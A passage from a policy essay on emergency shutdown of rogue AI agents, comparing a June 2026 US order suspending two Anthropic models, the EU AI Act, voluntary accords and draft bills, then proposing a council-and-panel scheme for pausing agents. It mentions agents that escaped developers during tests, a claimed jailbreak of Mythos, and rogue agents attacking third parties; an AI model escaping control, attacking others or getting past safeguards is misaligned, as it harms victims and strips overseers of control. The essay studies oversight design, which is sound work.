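| First renewal | Simple majority, for two or three months | 5 of 9 votes, for three days |
| Second renewal | 60%, for two months | 6 of 9 votes, for three days |
| Third renewal | 70%, for two months | 7 of 9 votes, for three days |
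| Later renewals | 80%, for two months each | 8 of 9 votes, for three days each |

A panel of nine is convenient because each step up in the voting threshold requires one more vote. On a panel of seven, thresholds of 60% and 70% would both require five votes.

Ackerman expected the rising thresholds to affect behaviour from the first day. An executive who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use emergency powers mildly. Legislators who dislike the emergency can support it at first, when voters are frightened, and end it later without looking weak. To stop a government from evading the thresholds by letting an emergency lapse and immediately declaring another, he proposed that the new one start at the high threshold, which would fall only gradually.

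The escalator suits a panic better than a faulty model, because fear usually fades, while a rogue agent that nobody has repaired is as dangerous on day 30 as on day one. By then, two of the nine panel members could end the stop by voting against it. But only the wider stop would end, and the bank and the suppliers could keep their own local cut-offs for as long as they liked. Ten days also gives a victim some time to seek a court order, although Binance needed twice as long to get its worldwide one. The greater risk is to companies that have never dealt with the agent and so have no account to suspend. If an agent attacks strangers, a court or regulator should take over before the stop loses the votes it needs to continue.

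Ackerman's critics might say that no set of rules can contain a real emergency. Two of the scholars he argues against, Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, would rather have officials openly break the law in a crisis and face legal liability unless the public approves afterwards. This leaves the ordinary rules unchanged and sets no new precedent. Ackerman replied that officials who get used to breaking the law may not stop. The approach also has a practical problem for AI agents, because a large cloud host can breach a contract, apologise and absorb the consequences, but a small supplier would probably do nothing.

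### How the US government stopped two models in a day

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Late that night, the company disabled both models for everyone, according to Kahn (2026). The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign staff. To block only foreign nationals, the company would have had to know every user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told AI developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

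9to5Mac, citing Axios, reports that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The administration had already tried and failed to prevent the model's release. Cybersecurity News (2026) attributes the concerns to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models, so it was not a neutral source, but its warning may still have been right.

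About two weeks later, the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls completely on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic promised to give federal reviewers early access to future models, so it is hard to say whether officials had decided that the models were safe or had got what they wanted. Bove points out that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models again also created uncertainty about the company's plans to sell shares to the public.

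The order was fast, but it did much worse on proportionality, because a restriction on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone. It would also have been a crude way to stop one agent. If the furniture maker's agent had run on Fable 5, the order would have stopped it along with every other agent that used the model, but the outsider could still have used the stolen supplier logins.

thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, includes a critic's warning that executive power of this kind is "ripe for abuse no matter the administration". Anthropic did not oppose the idea of such a power. In a statement that EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes, it said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

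### Other laws and commitments

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The AI Office has moved slowly so far. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's intrusions after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission disclosed this in October. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). That would be five or six months after the attack on Hugging Face.

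The Act also exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research. A recall in July would have had little effect anyway, because most of OpenAI's agents ran on a research model that was never on the market.

The White House accord of September 2026 gives no one the power to stop anything. Six companies signed it voluntarily: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting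 of an independent board committee. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the "very close" email, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates with Anthropic and the other companies.

Anthropic's leaked bill would give the US government an explicit but very narrow power to block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

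Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department's view. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This is a serious flaw, because a judge can't sensibly decide whether to block a model without weighing both harms.

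The bill's defenders can cite the company that lost two products overnight in June without a hearing, when a court would have asked for evidence. But the draft's thresholds would exclude nearly every agent incident so far, and its evaluators would have 72 hours to report even an imminent risk, which is far too long for a theft like the one at Binance. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the draft's override of state laws, and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other complaints.

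Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models would require them to accept shutdown. A model that follows the code would be easier to stop, but a rogue agent is the least likely to follow it. The code also covers only the model's behaviour and gives outside operators no right to order a stop.

| Measure | Who could order a stop | Could it stop an agent within hours? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Yes, by shutting down its model; this happened in June 2026 |
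| EU AI Act | European Commission | Very unlikely, and its reach over internal tests is in dispute |
| White House accord | Nobody | No |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Only if a judge acted the same day, and only in a catastrophe |
| Microsoft's draft code | Whoever Microsoft authorises | Yes, if the model obeys; it gives no power over other companies' models |

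None of these would have helped the furniture maker on a Friday evening. It needs an arrangement that its own bank, suppliers and providers have agreed to in advance.

### A three-stage design

One workable arrangement would be a membership scheme with the following rules.

1. Any operator may suspend an agent in its own system at once. It must tell the deployer within an hour, unless it suspects that an intruder is reading the deployer's messages.
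2. A council of five organisations may request a wider stop if three of them agree. The stop lasts 24 hours and applies to one agent and its sub-agents, never to a whole model. Members promise in their contracts to comply.
3. A panel of nine people who don't work for any member votes on extensions, using the rising majorities above. Council members have no say in who sits on it, much as a Roman consul couldn't appoint himself.
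4. The deployer gets the council's reasons immediately. The public gets them a week later.
5. A shared fund compensates anyone whose agent was neither compromised nor rogue.

Delaying publication of the reasons protects the investigation. Ackerman observed that details of an emergency operation can help an enemy on the day but are of little use after a week, so secrecy needn't last longer than that.

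Each deployer would have to give the council a list of the companies its agent deals with, so that the council can reach the right operators. The list should contain names and phone numbers but no credentials, because it would be a likely target for theft.

In the furniture maker's case, the bank blocks the strange payment at 8:40 p.m. and contacts the council. A council member calls the other companies on the list and learns about the odd delivery address. At 9:45, three members vote for a wider stop on new orders and payments. The second supplier keeps the timber in its warehouse. On Saturday morning the furniture maker replaces all five sets of credentials, the council lifts the stop at noon, and the panel never has to meet.

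Compensation is mainly a matter of fairness. Ackerman argued that innocent people whom the state detains in an emergency deserve full payment for their time, because they bear the burden of protecting everyone else. A company whose agent is stopped by mistake deserves compensation for the same reason. Compensation could also be fairly cheap. Suppose a scheme has 1,000 members and orders 200 stops a year, a tenth of them mistaken, and each mistaken stop causes an average loss of $5,000. A compensation fund would pay out $100,000 a year, or $100 per member. A trading firm could lose far more than $5,000 in a day, so the fund would need to limit each payout, and firms with more at stake would have to buy insurance.

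The operator that raised the alarm should pay only if it lied or was reckless, because charging it in other cases would lead operators to keep quiet.

### A forged request

Suppose a competitor of the furniture maker writes to the council in the bank's name and reports a theft. The competitor can't suspend the agent on its own, so it has to persuade three council members. They call the bank on the number they already have, and the bank says it knows of no theft.

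A forger who steals the council's signing key is more dangerous, since members have promised to obey the council's requests. The council should therefore publish the reference number of each genuine stop in a log that no one can change with the key alone. A member that receives a request without a matching entry can ignore it. If the forger gets into the log as well, a forged stop still expires after 24 hours, because the panel must approve any extension.

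A dishonest request can also come from a real member. A supplier that dislikes the purchasing agent might invent a suspicious order and sign the report with its own name. The council should ask for evidence that another operator can confirm. A supplier that invents evidence should repay the fund and lose its membership.

### A false alarm

Now suppose the odd delivery address is a warehouse the furniture maker has just rented, and the unfamiliar account belongs to the landlord. The council stops the agent at 9:45 p.m. The owner sees the message at 8 a.m. and shows the council the lease, and the council lifts the stop at 9 a.m. The agent was stopped for a little over 11 hours, mostly overnight. If it missed a $1,200 discount on timber, the fund pays that amount.

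The process works less well when the deployer can't be reached until Monday. The panel has to vote on Saturday evening after hearing only from the people who raised the alarm, and it may well take the deployer's silence as a sign of trouble. Someone on the panel's staff should be assigned to argue for the absent deployer. The fund could also pay less for hours when the deployer had nobody available, which would give companies a reason to arrange cover.

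Members who have seen ten unnecessary stops will be slow to obey the next order, so the council should publish how often it is wrong.

### A captured council

Three large AI companies with seats on the council could stop a small competitor's agent on the morning of an important sale. The 24-hour limit doesn't prevent this, because a day may be all they need. The competitor's best protection is compensation afterwards. If the panel finds that the three companies acted in bad faith, those companies should cover the whole loss themselves.

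They might also order a new stop each time the old one lapses. Ackerman's answer to repeated emergencies works here. A second stop of the same agent would need as many panel votes as the next extension of the first, and that number would fall by one for every three quiet days.

Rising majorities also tempt the council to hide its mistakes, since it will need a growing share of the panel's votes. Ackerman saw the same temptation for governments. The deployer should therefore be able to send its own logs to the panel without going through the council.

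A captured council can also do harm by refusing to order a pause, and an expiry date on pauses doesn't prevent this. If a member's own agent breaks into a stranger's servers, the other members may be reluctant to embarrass a company they work with every week. The member concerned shouldn't vote. If the council still refuses, the victim should be able to ask two on-call panel members to order the 24-hour stop. Substitutes should replace those two in any later vote on an extension. The victim keeps its local cut-off throughout.

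### An operator that refuses

The second supplier might receive a valid stop request and ship the timber anyway, because the order is worth $80,000. Making operators bear the losses that follow when they ignore a valid request would discourage this. If the supplier makes $16,000 on a genuine order and loses timber that cost it $64,000 on a fraudulent one, shipping is better than cancelling only if the chance of fraud is below 20%. Holding the order for a day is usually better than either, since a genuine customer will probably still want the timber on Monday.

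Operators are right to refuse some pause orders. For example, a hospital shouldn't cut off an agent halfway through changing a patient's prescription. It should tell the council within the hour why it can't comply and what it will do instead.

A company outside the scheme hasn't agreed to obey a pause order. If a developer runs a rogue agent on its own machines and won't stop it, the council can ask its members to block the agent's traffic, but it can't enter the developer's building to shut the agent down, so a government is needed. Commerce's June order took effect with no prior hearing and no expiry date, while Anthropic's bill would require the government to win in court before anything stopped. A better law would let a named agency order a stop for 72 hours on published grounds, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The judge should weigh the harm of stopping the agent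 against the harm of letting it run. If the machines are in a country that ignores the order, each operator can still use its local cut-off.
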